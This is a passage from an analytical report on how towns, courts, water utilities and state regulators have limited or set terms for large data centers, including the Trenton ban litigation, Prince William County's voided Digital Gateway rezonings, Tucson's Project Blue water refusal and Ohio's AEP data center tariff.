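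Prologis relies on a stricter test. It says Ohio protects developers who have valid permits and have spent substantial sums because of them, and that it has spent more than $42 million. The permits look like the stronger part of its case, since the city issued them under the rules then in force and an appeal against the site plan failed. The spending is easier to dispute because, at the Saline Township project's cost per megawatt, a 250 MW data center would cost about $1.25 billion, and $42 million would be about 3% of that. Some courts compare a developer's spending with the total cost, while others consider only whether the sum is large. Residents might also argue that Prologis spent some of the money after it knew a ban was possible, though it would be odd to expect a company to stop work whenever its opponents start collecting signatures.

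The city says it will defend the lawsuit, and it is still considering the demand to revoke the certificate. Some residents doubt that it will try hard, because it approved the project and resisted the vote. *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (Nissley, 2026) reports that they asked to join the case on November 19, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal". Without them, the two sides could agree on a settlement like Saline Township's. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Construction was continuing in mid-November (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*), so the ban has not yet held back any of the 250 MW. If Prologis wins only on vested rights, the ban would still apply to the next developer.

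### The November 2026 ballot measures

Trenton's amendment was one of 41 local measures about data centers on ballots that day. Voters went against data centers in 40 of them, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, which Giella cites. They passed 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects.

These places are not a random sample, because opponents tend to organise where a project is already unpopular and a petition succeeds only if many people sign it. But this selection effect is a weaker explanation for the 13 defeats of supportive measures and for margins like Trenton's, and national polling is consistent with the local results.

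It is harder to tell from the vote how much capacity will go unbuilt. A measure that only expresses opposition does not block any project, and a new ban may come too late to stop projects that already have permits. The 13 rejections could be more durable than some of the bans, because a developer who needed one of the rejected measures to go ahead still lacks an approval and has little basis for claiming a vested right.

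### Prince William County, Virginia

Prince William County approved the Digital Gateway, once billed as the world's largest data center development, but neighbours persuaded the courts to undo the approval. The three rezonings covered 1,760 acres near Manassas National Battlefield Park and allowed up to 37 data centers with about 22 million square feet of space. Compass Datacenters planned the largest part, and QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, planned the rest.

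W.Media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026) gives the project's maximum power demand as 5 GW. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which supported the neighbours in court, estimates 3 to 6 GW, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Even 3 GW would be about twice the peak draw of the largest AI data center now operating. But the developers would have built the project in stages over many years and may never have reached those figures.

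The county wanted the tax revenue. Ann Wheeler, then chair of its board of supervisors, said data centers were due to bring in about $65 million in the 2020 budget and $550 million in the 2027 budget. The board amended its comprehensive plan in November 2022 to make way for the project. The planning commission and county staff both recommended against the rezonings, but the board approved them four to three in December 2023, at the end of a 27-hour meeting.

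#### The missing newspaper advertisement

State law required the county to advertise the hearing in a newspaper twice, at least six days apart. The county's ordinance required at least five days between the second advertisement and the hearing. The county also had to say in the advertisements where residents could read the proposed rezonings.

The county planned to advertise its December 12 hearing in *The Washington Post* on November 28 and December 5. Its clerk sent the request but missed the deadline to confirm it, so the first advertisement never ran. The county advertised instead on December 2, 5 and 9. The first two advertisements were only three days apart, and the last ran only three days before the hearing. Residents could not read the proposed rezonings until December 7, after two advertisements had appeared.

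A lawyer for some of the neighbours wrote to the board the day before the hearing to point out the defects and threaten a lawsuit. Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed by five votes to three.

Two groups of neighbours sued within the 30 days that Virginia allows. One trial judge dismissed their claims, while another held a five-day trial and struck down all three rezonings. The Court of Appeals of Virginia ruled for the neighbours in both cases on March 31, 2026. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, held that the rezonings were void from the start. The county had argued that people who knew about the hearing, or spoke at it, could not complain about the advertisements. Raphael replied that the advertisements protect the public's right to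 notice, not just the plaintiffs'.

Raphael accepted that missing a deadline by one day can void a rezoning, but said the legislature had deliberately chosen a strict rule. The defects also had practical effects, even though the hearing included more than 17 hours of public comment. People who saw the first two advertisements could not yet read what the board was going to vote on, and the developers revised their binding promises to the county during the night of the hearing, too late for staff to check them thoroughly.

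#### Why the county did not vote again

The board could have advertised properly and approved the project again. Instead, it voted unanimously in April not to appeal (Boleman, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*, 2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) reported that Compass had given up its part of the site. QTS appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court but withdrew in early July (Potomac Local News, *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project*, 2026), which left the March decision as the final ruling.

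By then, voters had removed the supervisors who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which also backed the neighbours, told *Northern Virginia Magazine* that the new board would not have approved it, and that public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project itself". This seems right, because the notice error cancelled the old approval but could not have kept the project out if the board still wanted it.

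The board's later votes support Merritt's view. In July it unanimously refused to amend the comprehensive plan for another data center project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September it ended by-right approvals for data centers, Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. The 2022 plan amendment for the Digital Gateway still stands, so a future board could rezone the land without amending the plan again.

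### When a local refusal holds

A local government can refuse a project most safely before the developer has any approval. The 2,000-acre project that Prince William County turned down in July had not reached the rezoning stage, so its developer had no permit to support a vested right. The Digital Gateway's developers were in a similar position after the court declared their rezonings void, and an earlier court order had stopped them from starting construction during the appeals. Prologis has permits and a building site, so Trenton's ban is much harder to enforce against it.

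Refusing a data center early may not keep it out if the township has nowhere else to put one, as Saline Township found. In a state with a strong rule against exclusionary zoning, a township that wants to keep data centers off its farmland may do better to allow them in another district first. Lucas hoped that having one industrial site would protect Saline Township from another exclusionary zoning lawsuit.

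The locality also needs the legal power to refuse data centers. Hill County was the first county in Texas to ban new data centers for a year. A developer sued, arguing that the county had no authority to impose the ban, and the county repealed it within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. A cryptocurrency mining company has sued Hawkins, Tennessee, claiming that a ban there violated its rights to due process and equal protection. In Michigan, the developer of a proposed 100 MW data center at a former steel site is suing the city of Gibraltar over a one-year moratorium, according to Allnutt's *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (2026). A state legislature can also take away a locality's power to refuse.

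Virginia's advertising rules apply to any zoning ordinance, so a county that rushed through a ban on data centers could lose it for the same reason that Prince William County lost its rezonings. But neighbours cannot count on a procedural mistake to overturn an approval. In November 2026 an Illinois judge dismissed a lawsuit against Sangamon County's approval of zoning for a hyperscale data center (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*).

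Finally, a local government needs the money to defend its zoning decision in court and the will to win. Related Digital's parent company says it has more than $60 billion of development and acquisition activity, and a township of 2,277 people could not easily risk a long case against it. Larger cities and counties can afford better lawyers, but Trenton's residents evidently worry more about the city's motives than its budget.

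Even a refusal that survives all this applies to only one locality. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, told *Northern Virginia Magazine* that investment is shifting towards Texas and the Midwest. He attributes the shift to power supply as well as local opposition, so it is hard to say how much of the shift zoning has caused. Some Midwestern localities are still open to data centers. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) reports that in October a planning commission in Van Buren Township, Michigan, cleared the last major permitting hurdle for a 1 GW Google data center.

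## Tucson's refusal to supply water to Project Blue

A city can refuse to supply a data center with water even where it has no say over the zoning. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply Project Blue, a campus planned on 290 acres just outside the city limits. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to a cooling system that needs very little water, found groundwater for its remaining needs and started building.

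### The water deal on offer

Pima County, which owned the land, had already agreed to the project. On June 17, 2025, its Board of Supervisors rezoned the site and voted three to two to sell it to Beale, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025). The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would have made city water available. This Is Tucson reports that a 2023 county memo named Amazon Web Services as the end user, though Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* later suggested that Amazon might not be the client.

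According to the City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025), the first phase would draw 250 to 350 MW and use an average of 440 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The full campus would draw 400 to 600 MW and use 870 acre-feet, about as much as two local golf courses. Beale was also considering a second site inside the city, which would draw 500 to 700 MW and use another 1,040 acre-feet.

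Nearly all of this would be reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. Beale would spend $100 million on an 18-mile pipeline and other infrastructure. Until these were ready, it would cool the first phase with drinking water for up to two years. The two sites would have used about 6% of the city's reclaimed supply. The city was delivering only about 40% of that supply to customers.

The draft agreement would have given Tucson some control over the campus once it was running. According to the city's *Project Blue* web page, Tucson would have capped each site's water use, charged about $750 per acre-foot to pay for replacement water, and shut off the supply if Beale did not comply. The cap and the threat of a shut-off mattered more than the charge, which would have come to about $330,000 a year for the first phase, a trivial amount for a $3.6 billion project.

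### The vote and the redesign

Hundreds of residents doubted that the city could enforce those terms. Confidentiality agreements had kept much of the project secret until that summer. Council member Nikki Lee, who represents the neighbouring part of the city, warned the day before the vote that Beale had other sites available. New Project Media's *ZONING* quotes her as saying that refusing "removes us from the process entirely and places that responsibility elsewhere".

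The council, including Lee, voted unanimously against the project on August 6 (AZ Luminaria's *Tucson city council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025)). It ended negotiations, cancelled the annexation hearing, and told staff to speed up an ordinance on large water users and start writing zoning rules for large data centers (City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025)).

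Six weeks later, Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced that it would cool the data center with air and a closed loop of recirculating water. The new design would consume no water for industrial cooling, and its power limit stayed at 286 MW. The expected tax revenue for the county and state barely changed. Tucson, however, gave up an estimated $97 million over ten years and the pipeline that would have let other customers replace drinking water with reclaimed water.

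### How cooling trades water for electricity

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In an evaporative system, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and removes the heat. This needs relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. A closed-loop system reuses the same water, and fans and refrigeration machines called chillers transfer its heat to the outside air. The chillers work hardest on summer afternoons, when homes also need the most power.

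Project Blue's two designs can be compared fairly directly because both had the same power limit. The original design would use about 154 acre-feet a year per 100 MW, somewhat less than the 213 acre-feet implied by the IEA's average for American data centers. Beale expects the new design to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day across the whole 286 MW campus, mainly in kitchens and bathrooms, or 6 to 8 acre-feet a year per 100 MW. Filling the loop takes another one to three million gallons for the whole campus, and Beale would replace that water about every five to ten years.

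How much more electricity air cooling would use is less certain. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, referred This Is Tucson to a 2022 study of two data centers in the Phoenix area, in which the air-cooled one was almost 13% less energy-efficient. If that means 13% more power for the same computing, a 100 MW site would need another 13 MW, about as much as 10,400 households use.

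| 100 MW site | Original water-cooled design | Closed-loop air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water used on site each year | 154 acre-feet (50 million gallons) | 6 to 8 acre-feet (about 2 to 2.5 million gallons) |
| Power needed for the same computing | 100 MW | 113 MW |
| Computing possible if power stays at 100 MW | 100% | About 88% |

The last row fits Project Blue best because Beale did not get a higher power limit. By these figures, the redesign cut on-site water use by about 95% and could reduce the campus's computing by the amount that 33 MW would have supported. But a comparison of two buildings is weak evidence. The air-cooled building in Phoenix used only about 66% less water than the other, so it was probably not much like Beale's design. Kapiloff and Routhier (2025) also note that water use per unit of electricity varies widely with climate and design.

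Air cooling may not save water overall, because many power plants use water too. *Thirst for Data*, Anderson and Stellato's review of state legislation, reports that American data centers used 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023 and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion more. If they all stopped using water on site and used 13% more electricity as a result, power plants would consume about 27 billion more gallons, exceeding the savings. The IEA's much lower estimate of off-site use suggests that air cooling does save water, since a 100 MW site would save up to 190,000 gallons a day and add at most about 44,000 elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the power source, because solar panels need very little water. A city council may reasonably care more about its own water supply than about a distant power plant's.

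### Getting power and land without the city

Beale still needed electricity from Tucson Electric Power (TEP), the local utility. On December 3, 2025, the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility commission, voted four to one to approve a contract for up to 286 MW. The commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025) describes a ten-year contract that sets minimum monthly bills and requires the developer to pay for any equipment that serves only its campus. TEP's *Data Center Campus Proposal* adds that the developer must pay a termination fee if it leaves early.

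The commissioners did not think they could keep the project off the grid. TEP has a duty to serve it, and they said that without the contract the data center would have connected on the ordinary terms for heavy users, with fewer protections for other customers. "We don't get to say what they build," commissioner Rene Lopez said, according to *Arizona Corporation Commission gives green light to Project Blue power agreement* (AZ Luminaria, 2025). Rachel Walden, who voted against the contract, wanted a longer one with tougher penalties for leaving early. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has since challenged the approval in court. *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*, from her office, argues that the contract unlawfully lets TEP and Beale set electricity rates between themselves.

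The land sale had depended on annexation, but Beale waived that condition, saying it protected the buyer. An opponent wanted the county to refuse to complete the sale anyway, but acknowledged that Beale would probably sue (Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025)). Instead, the supervisors voted three to two to approve a binding agreement with Beale (Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*).

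That agreement requires air cooling and a water source approved by the Arizona Department of Water Resources, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Tucson's refusal prompted the redesign, but the county made the redesign binding. It could do so because it still owned the land Beale wanted to buy.

### Groundwater rights and construction water

The campus still needs some water for staff, firefighting and filling the cooling loop. A company tied to the project, Bobcat Tucson Water, obtained state permits for two wells on the site. The Arizona Daily Star dates the permits to January 2026, while the law firm Gammage & Burnham (2026) dates the approval to May. The permits allow the wells to pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year. That is more than four times what Beale expects to use, but 22% of what the first phase would have used under the original design.

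Arizona's 1980 groundwater law restricts new pumping around Tucson but preserved the rights of people who were already using groundwater. Gammage & Burnham explain that owners can sell some of these rights separately from the land. With state approval, a buyer can pump from a new well elsewhere in the same management area. The state checks that the right is valid and that the well meets its rules, including limits on harm to neighbouring wells. It does not judge whether a data center is a good use of the water. The requirement to prove a 100-year water supply applies to housing subdivisions but not to data centers.

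Beale might have obtained more groundwater by another route. According to a draft report by Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy, quoted by This Is Tucson, an industrial user within three miles of a water provider's service area must first ask that provider for water. If the provider refuses and the user meets the other legal tests, the state must issue a permit to pump groundwater for up to 50 years. The user does not have to replenish what it pumps. A city that refuses to sell recycled water may therefore end up with a data center drawing on the aquifer. Because Project Blue will use air cooling, it will take far less groundwater than the reclaimed water it would have used under the original design, so Tucson's refusal looks better on this point than it would have under that design.

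The project had more trouble with water during construction. In late April 2026, Beale's contractor obtained a meter from the city's water utility and trucked water to the site to control dust. The city revoked the meter and demanded two acre-feet of water credits in return. County inspectors found dust violations on May 8 and 11 and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another source of water. In July, a recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash, according to *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026).

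These disputes have not stopped the project. By December 2026 the wells were in place, and Beale said it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). In 2025 the city expected construction of that phase to run from 2026 to 2029 and operations to start in 2027 at the earliest. Those dates show no clear sign of a lasting delay.

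### Water rules in wetter states

Western states generally give the oldest water rights priority in a shortage. In most eastern states, owners of riverside land may make reasonable use of the water, and many states require a permit for large withdrawals. Regional compacts can also restrict water use. The Great Lakes compact, which eight states joined and Congress approved in 2008, bans most transfers of water out of the lakes' drainage basin, with exceptions for some communities on or near its edge. A town inside the basin can sell lake water to a data center, but one a few miles outside may have no right to any. The compact is therefore more likely to affect where a water-cooled data center is built than whether it is built.

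Local governments can limit data centers' water use even where water is plentiful. Michigan's Saline Township secured a ban on water cooling in its settlement with Related Digital. As in Pima County, the limit came from bargaining over land, not from a water permit.

Some states have begun to regulate data centers' water use directly. The federal Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2026 that it would not set national standards. Anderson and Stellato found many state bills in 2025 and 2026 but few that became law. Four did:

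- **Utah** requires developers of large data centers to tell the local water provider and the state how much water they expect to use at least 90 days before construction starts. Operators must then report their actual use each year, and the state publishes the figures.
- **Minnesota** must consider conservation measures, including closed-loop cooling, before it permits a data center to consume more than 100 million gallons a year. It can also require a test of the aquifer.
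- **Florida** requires a hearing on every water permit for a large data center and must refuse a use that would harm local water resources. Applicants seeking at least 100,000 gallons a day must submit a conservation plan, and the state must require reclaimed water where it is available and practical.
- **Idaho** has declared that data centers' water use conflicts with the public interest, which could make new water rights harder to obtain. The law may have little effect on data centers that buy water from a city, because the city already holds the rights.

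Utah's law relies on disclosure, and its fine for a missing report is at most $100 a day. The Minnesota and Florida laws are stronger, but developers can avoid much of the extra review by using less water. A data center using water at the rate in Project Blue's original design would pass Minnesota's threshold at about 200 MW and Florida's at about 73 MW. With air cooling, the full 286 MW Project Blue would stay well below both thresholds. Vermont's legislature went further and passed a bill requiring closed-loop cooling or a system that uses equally little water, but the governor vetoed it.

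### Where water still limits data centers

Refusing water is most likely to stop a project where electricity is also scarce. A developer who cannot get another 13 MW for every 100 MW has to accept less computing, generate the extra power on site or build elsewhere. A city that owns both its water and its electric utility may have more leverage than Tucson, which controlled only the water.

Water utilities may also have more leverage over data centers that already run on evaporative cooling, because replacing a cooling system is much harder than changing the design of one that hasn't been built. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers consumed about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Anderson and Stellato. A limit there could force Google to reduce computing or rebuild its cooling, although a city that depends on the company's taxes may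 not want to impose one. Tucson would have had similar leverage over Project Blue if it had accepted the original deal.

Utilities are already using supply limits to change the designs of new sites. Aurora Water, near Denver, refuses to serve the least efficient large users but invites developers to discuss how they could meet its rules. The Morrison Institute counted ten Arizona water providers with limits on new large users by September 2025. Grist reports that Arizona's data centers and chip factories have not yet caused a major rise in the state's water consumption, partly because of new cooling technology and recycling, though companies' secrecy makes their individual effects hard to measure.

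Developers seem willing to pay for air cooling. Beale also plans to use it at a data center complex in nearby Marana, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Microsoft began deploying a closed-loop system in 2024 and intends to use it in all its future data centers. If more companies do the same, cities will have less to gain by threatening to withhold water.

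## Ohio's electricity terms for data centers

Arizona's commissioners thought they could set terms for Project Blue's power but could not keep the campus off the grid. Ohio shows how much a state can do by setting terms alone. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a separate tariff for large new data centers served by AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and much of the rest of the state. These data centers must pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Seven months later, developers had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, down from about 30 GW of requests, though they would probably never have built much of the 30 GW even without the tariff.

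### The pause around Columbus

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio and put their requests in a queue. The commission's order on the tariff, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case, sets out the utility's reasons. Demand in central Ohio peaked at about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW from data centers, and AEP Ohio had already signed contracts that would add 4,400 MW by 2030. No power plant in the area supplies the regional grid, so the electricity has to arrive over transmission lines. The utility's planners warned that adding much more demand without new lines could cause blackouts. By 2024 more than 50 customers were waiting, with requests for over 30,000 MW, about three times the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers.

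No public body voted for the pause, which lasted 28 months, more than twice as long as New York expects its own to last. Google complained that AEP Ohio took more than a year to notify the commission, until it applied for the new tariff in May 2024.

### The duty to serve

Ohio law gives AEP Ohio a duty to serve, which requires it to meet customers' reasonable needs and provide "physically adequate service". Google, Meta's subsidiary Sidecat and the energy company One Power argued that the pause broke this duty. They pointed out that AEP Ohio was still connecting all other customers.

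AEP Ohio replied that the duty has limits. It said that connecting everyone would have endangered the supply to existing customers, and that giving everyone a partial connection would have left the data centers with inadequate service. It cited a 2006 case about the aluminium company Ormet, in which the commission found a utility's service inadequate because the utility could not supply Ormet without putting other customers at risk. It also argued that regulators cannot make a utility extend its network without adequate payment.

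The commission accepted the pause as a temporary measure and ordered AEP Ohio to end it once the new tariff took effect. A shortage of transmission lines can therefore justify a long delay in Ohio. But the commission did not claim the power to refuse data centers permanently, and the legislature would probably have to change the duty to serve before the commission could do so.

The pause may also have helped AEP Ohio in the tariff negotiations. Several opponents complained that developers could not get power until the case was over, which pressured them to accept the utility's terms.

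### What the tariff requires

Two groups proposed rival settlements in October 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Sidecat signed the first, along with energy suppliers and some manufacturers. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others signed the second, according to PUCO (2025). The commission voted 5–0 to adopt the second with a small change.

| | The technology companies' proposal | The tariff the commission adopted |
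|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves the grid is short of capacity there | New data centers above 25 MW, and existing ones that expand by more than that |
| Minimum payment | Up to 75% to 85% of reserved capacity, with the lower caps for longer contracts | 60% of reserved capacity at 25 MW, rising to 85% at about 117 MW |
| Ramp-up | Up to four years, starting at 30% of full capacity | Up to four years, starting at 50% |
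| Contract after ramp-up | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Early exit | After year 5 for one year's charges, or after year 7 or 9 for nothing | Five years after ramp-up, for three years of minimum charges |
| Financial security | Only from 75 MW, and not from customers with a strong credit rating or ample cash | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has both a strong credit rating and ample cash |

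AEP Ohio's previous tariff had a minimum payment of 65%, according to the law firm Vorys (2025). The formula for the new one appears on AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page. Suppose a company reserves 100 MW and, after the ramp-up, never uses more than 40 MW. AEP Ohio bills it for the greater of two amounts:

- 85% of its highest demand in the previous 11 months, which is 34 MW.
- An amount based on the capacity it reserved, which is 57.5 MW for the first 75 MW plus all of the remaining 25 MW, or 82.5 MW.

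The company therefore pays grid charges on 82.5 MW, more than twice what it uses. It buys the electricity itself separately, often from a competing supplier.

The cost of that unused capacity is modest for a company that intends to build. An expert for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, estimated the revenue from minimum payments at the transmission charges then in force, which works out to about $545,000 in today's money for each megawatt billed over eight years. At that rate, the company would pay about $23 million for the 42.5 MW it does not use, while building a 100 MW data center would cost about $500 million at the Saline Township project's cost per megawatt. The minimum payments are a much bigger risk for a developer who has an option on land but no tenant, and who would have to guarantee half of the payments when signing the contract.

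A customer who leaves five years after the ramp-up pays three more years of minimum charges, for a total of eight years, the same as if it had stayed. A developer who cancels before the power is connected, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility spent on the connection.

Some of the terms give AEP Ohio leverage over data centers that are already running. If a data center draws over 1 MW more than it reserved, the utility can suspend its service with the commission's approval. A developer cannot avoid the tariff by splitting a site into several buildings of less than 25 MW, because AEP Ohio adds their loads together.

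### The companies' objections

The technology companies accepted that large customers should pay for some capacity they don't use. The Data Center Coalition conceded that, on many terms, the difference between the two settlements was only "a matter of degree". The main dispute was whether AEP Ohio could single out data centers.

Ohio law forbids a utility to charge customers differently for the same service in substantially the same circumstances. The companies said a 100 MW data center and a 100 MW factory get the same service, and that AEP Ohio had to prove an "actual and measurable" difference between them. They noted that AEP's utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms that apply to all large customers. The commission held that AEP Ohio needed only a reasonable basis for the distinction. It said that data centers run close to full power day and night, and that a downturn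 in their industry or a jump in efficiency could reduce demand from all of them at once. It added that a data center that forecasts its needs accurately pays the same rates as before.

The commission's best argument is the one about shared risk. If a car factory closes, a chemical plant may still expand, but data centers accounted for about 90% of the contracted growth in central Ohio. It is less clear why a large factory that needs a new power line should make a smaller commitment than a data center next door.

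The companies also said the minimum payments were higher than necessary. The Data Center Coalition's expert calculated that a 60% minimum would bring in about $2.1 billion over eight years, more than the $1.2 billion cost of a major new transmission line over 40 years. AEP Ohio replied that central Ohio might need three such lines. Three at that price would cost $3.6 billion, which a 60% minimum on the same data centers would not cover. The right minimum therefore depended on how many data centers would arrive, which neither side knew.

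According to Sidecat, AEP Ohio supported its claim of a shortage with only a one-page summary of three scenarios it had studied before the pause. The commission said it was "unconcerned" that the utility had not conducted a study during the pause, because the purpose of stopping new contracts was obvious. It also refused to exempt data centers in parts of Ohio with spare capacity, reasoning that the grid is interconnected. Its one concession was to let a developer's financial backer provide the security if the backer also signs the contract.

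Manufacturers have taken the case to the Ohio Supreme Court. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) warns that the precedent could be used against other industries. In March 2026, the state's consumer advocate, the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, filed a brief defending the tariff, according to the Scioto Post (2026). Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the technology companies' proposal would have shifted more costs onto households. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

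### What happened to the 30 GW

When the pause ended, developers who wanted to stay in the queue had to pay for an engineering study and show that they controlled a site. Requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW at 36 sites. AEP Ohio then offered contracts, and developers signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026).

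AEP Ohio credits the tariff with removing speculative projects. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich 2026) quotes an official at the utility calling them "tire kickers." This explanation is convincing for much of the first drop, because the study cost at most $100,000. A developer who won't pay that, or doesn't have a site, is not about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a data center. But the first drop may also include real projects that gave up on central Ohio during the 28-month pause, and the figures don't distinguish these from speculative ones.

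The second drop, of about 7.4 GW, is harder to interpret. These developers had paid for a study and then declined a long contract with large penalties. Some may have had no tenant, while others may have found a better offer elsewhere or decided that AEP Ohio would connect them too late. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critique by the Buckeye Institute, a think tank, argues that the tariff encourages data centers to generate their own power. It says a grid connection can take four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can be running in 12 to 18 months. That difference would be a reason to leave the grid even under a more generous tariff. Nobody seems to have traced where the 7.4 GW went, so Ohio could have lost anywhere from almost no real computing capacity to several gigawatts of it.

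The manufacturers think the 30 GW figure was misleading from the start. Their association's president said in a statement quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that AEP Ohio had used the number in the media but never as a planning forecast. AEP Ohio had acknowledged in the tariff case that some of this demand might not appear.

The forecasts matter because PJM, the regional grid operator, secures generating capacity in advance to meet expected demand, so customers may already be paying for data centers that never open. AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, told PJM in September 2025 that its projections included every project that had paid for a study. The manufacturers said the projections were at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.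 The later fall to 5.6 GW suggests their doubts were justified.

AEP Ohio still has 17,861 MW of data centers under contract and expects all of it to come online by 2035. It signed contracts for 12,219 MW of that before the tariff took effect, so the tariff covers less than a third of the total. The older contracts are exempt for now, but AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change this. If it does, the state would be imposing new terms on existing data centers, which zoning can rarely do.

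Little of the capacity under the new tariff is likely to be running yet. AEP expected to send the first contracts by November 2025, and the projects are due to start operating by 2030. Utility Dive reports that about 2 GW of data centers came online across AEP's utilities in several states in the third quarter of 2025, but they must have signed up under earlier terms. In February 2026, PJM chose a major transmission project for the Columbus area, which AEP is helping to develop (AEP, 2026).

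The commission has continued to add rules, including an August 2026 order that requires data centers to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). It has also acted to keep the cost of supplying data centers out of the default electricity price that other customers pay, according to a release in the Athens County Independent.

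### Similar terms in other states

Other states wrote special terms for computing before Ohio did. Wyoming approved a tariff for cryptocurrency miners in 2019, and Idaho and Arkansas followed in 2022. The Ohio commission cited all three. Regulators have also approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, according to Utility Dive. EPRI (2025) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion proposed a 14-year minimum contract for customers of 25 MW or more that run at a steady high load. Virginia's commission approved a version of it in November 2025. Michigan obtained similar commitments from Green Chile Ventures, and Arizona from Project Blue, through individual contracts.

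None of these terms appears to let a utility refuse a data center that accepts them. Trenton's ban also has a 25 MW threshold, but the city can forbid construction because it controls land use and has no duty to serve.

As such terms spread, developers will find it harder to avoid them by moving, which makes each state's terms more effective. But their spread also suggests that developers can accept them. Most of the companies that opposed Ohio's tariff argued for a smaller commitment, and a data center with a tenant and a realistic forecast of its electricity use loses little by signing.

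### How voters can influence a commission

In most states, the governor appoints utility commissioners, usually with the legislature's approval. Ohio's governor chooses its five commissioners from a shortlist, and the state senate confirms them. Voters who dislike a commission decision can therefore vote only against the governor or their legislators, who have many other responsibilities.

About ten states elect their utility commissioners, including Arizona and Georgia. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican commissioners, Tim Echols and Fitz Johnson, with the Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard. Rising electricity bills dominated the campaign, and much of the argument over who was to blame was about data centers. The result was a warning to other commissioners, but it did not immediately change policy. The Democrats had won only two of the commission's five seats,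 and before they took office the old commission approved nearly 10 GW of new power supply for Georgia Power, mainly to serve data centers.

An election can put people on a commission who will demand longer contracts or larger deposits from data centers, but it does not remove the utility's duty to serve them. Candidates who promise to keep data centers off the grid may therefore be promising more than the office allows.

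### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House has asked technology companies to accept similar principles voluntarily. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation to meet their data centers' demand and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them (Power Magazine, *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). By the end of July, 23 governors and 187 utilities and developers, including AEP, had also signed (Tom's Hardware, *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'*, 2026).

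Ohio's tariff mostly protects other customers from paying for unused wires, while the pledge also covers power plants. This matters because new data centers can raise everyone's electricity prices if generation does not keep up with demand.

But the pledge is not binding. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026) describes it as a voluntary industry commitment in place of new legal mandates. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted it would shield households from higher bills. A news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Signs Trump Data Center Pledge* says "making it real will fall to utilities and regulators".

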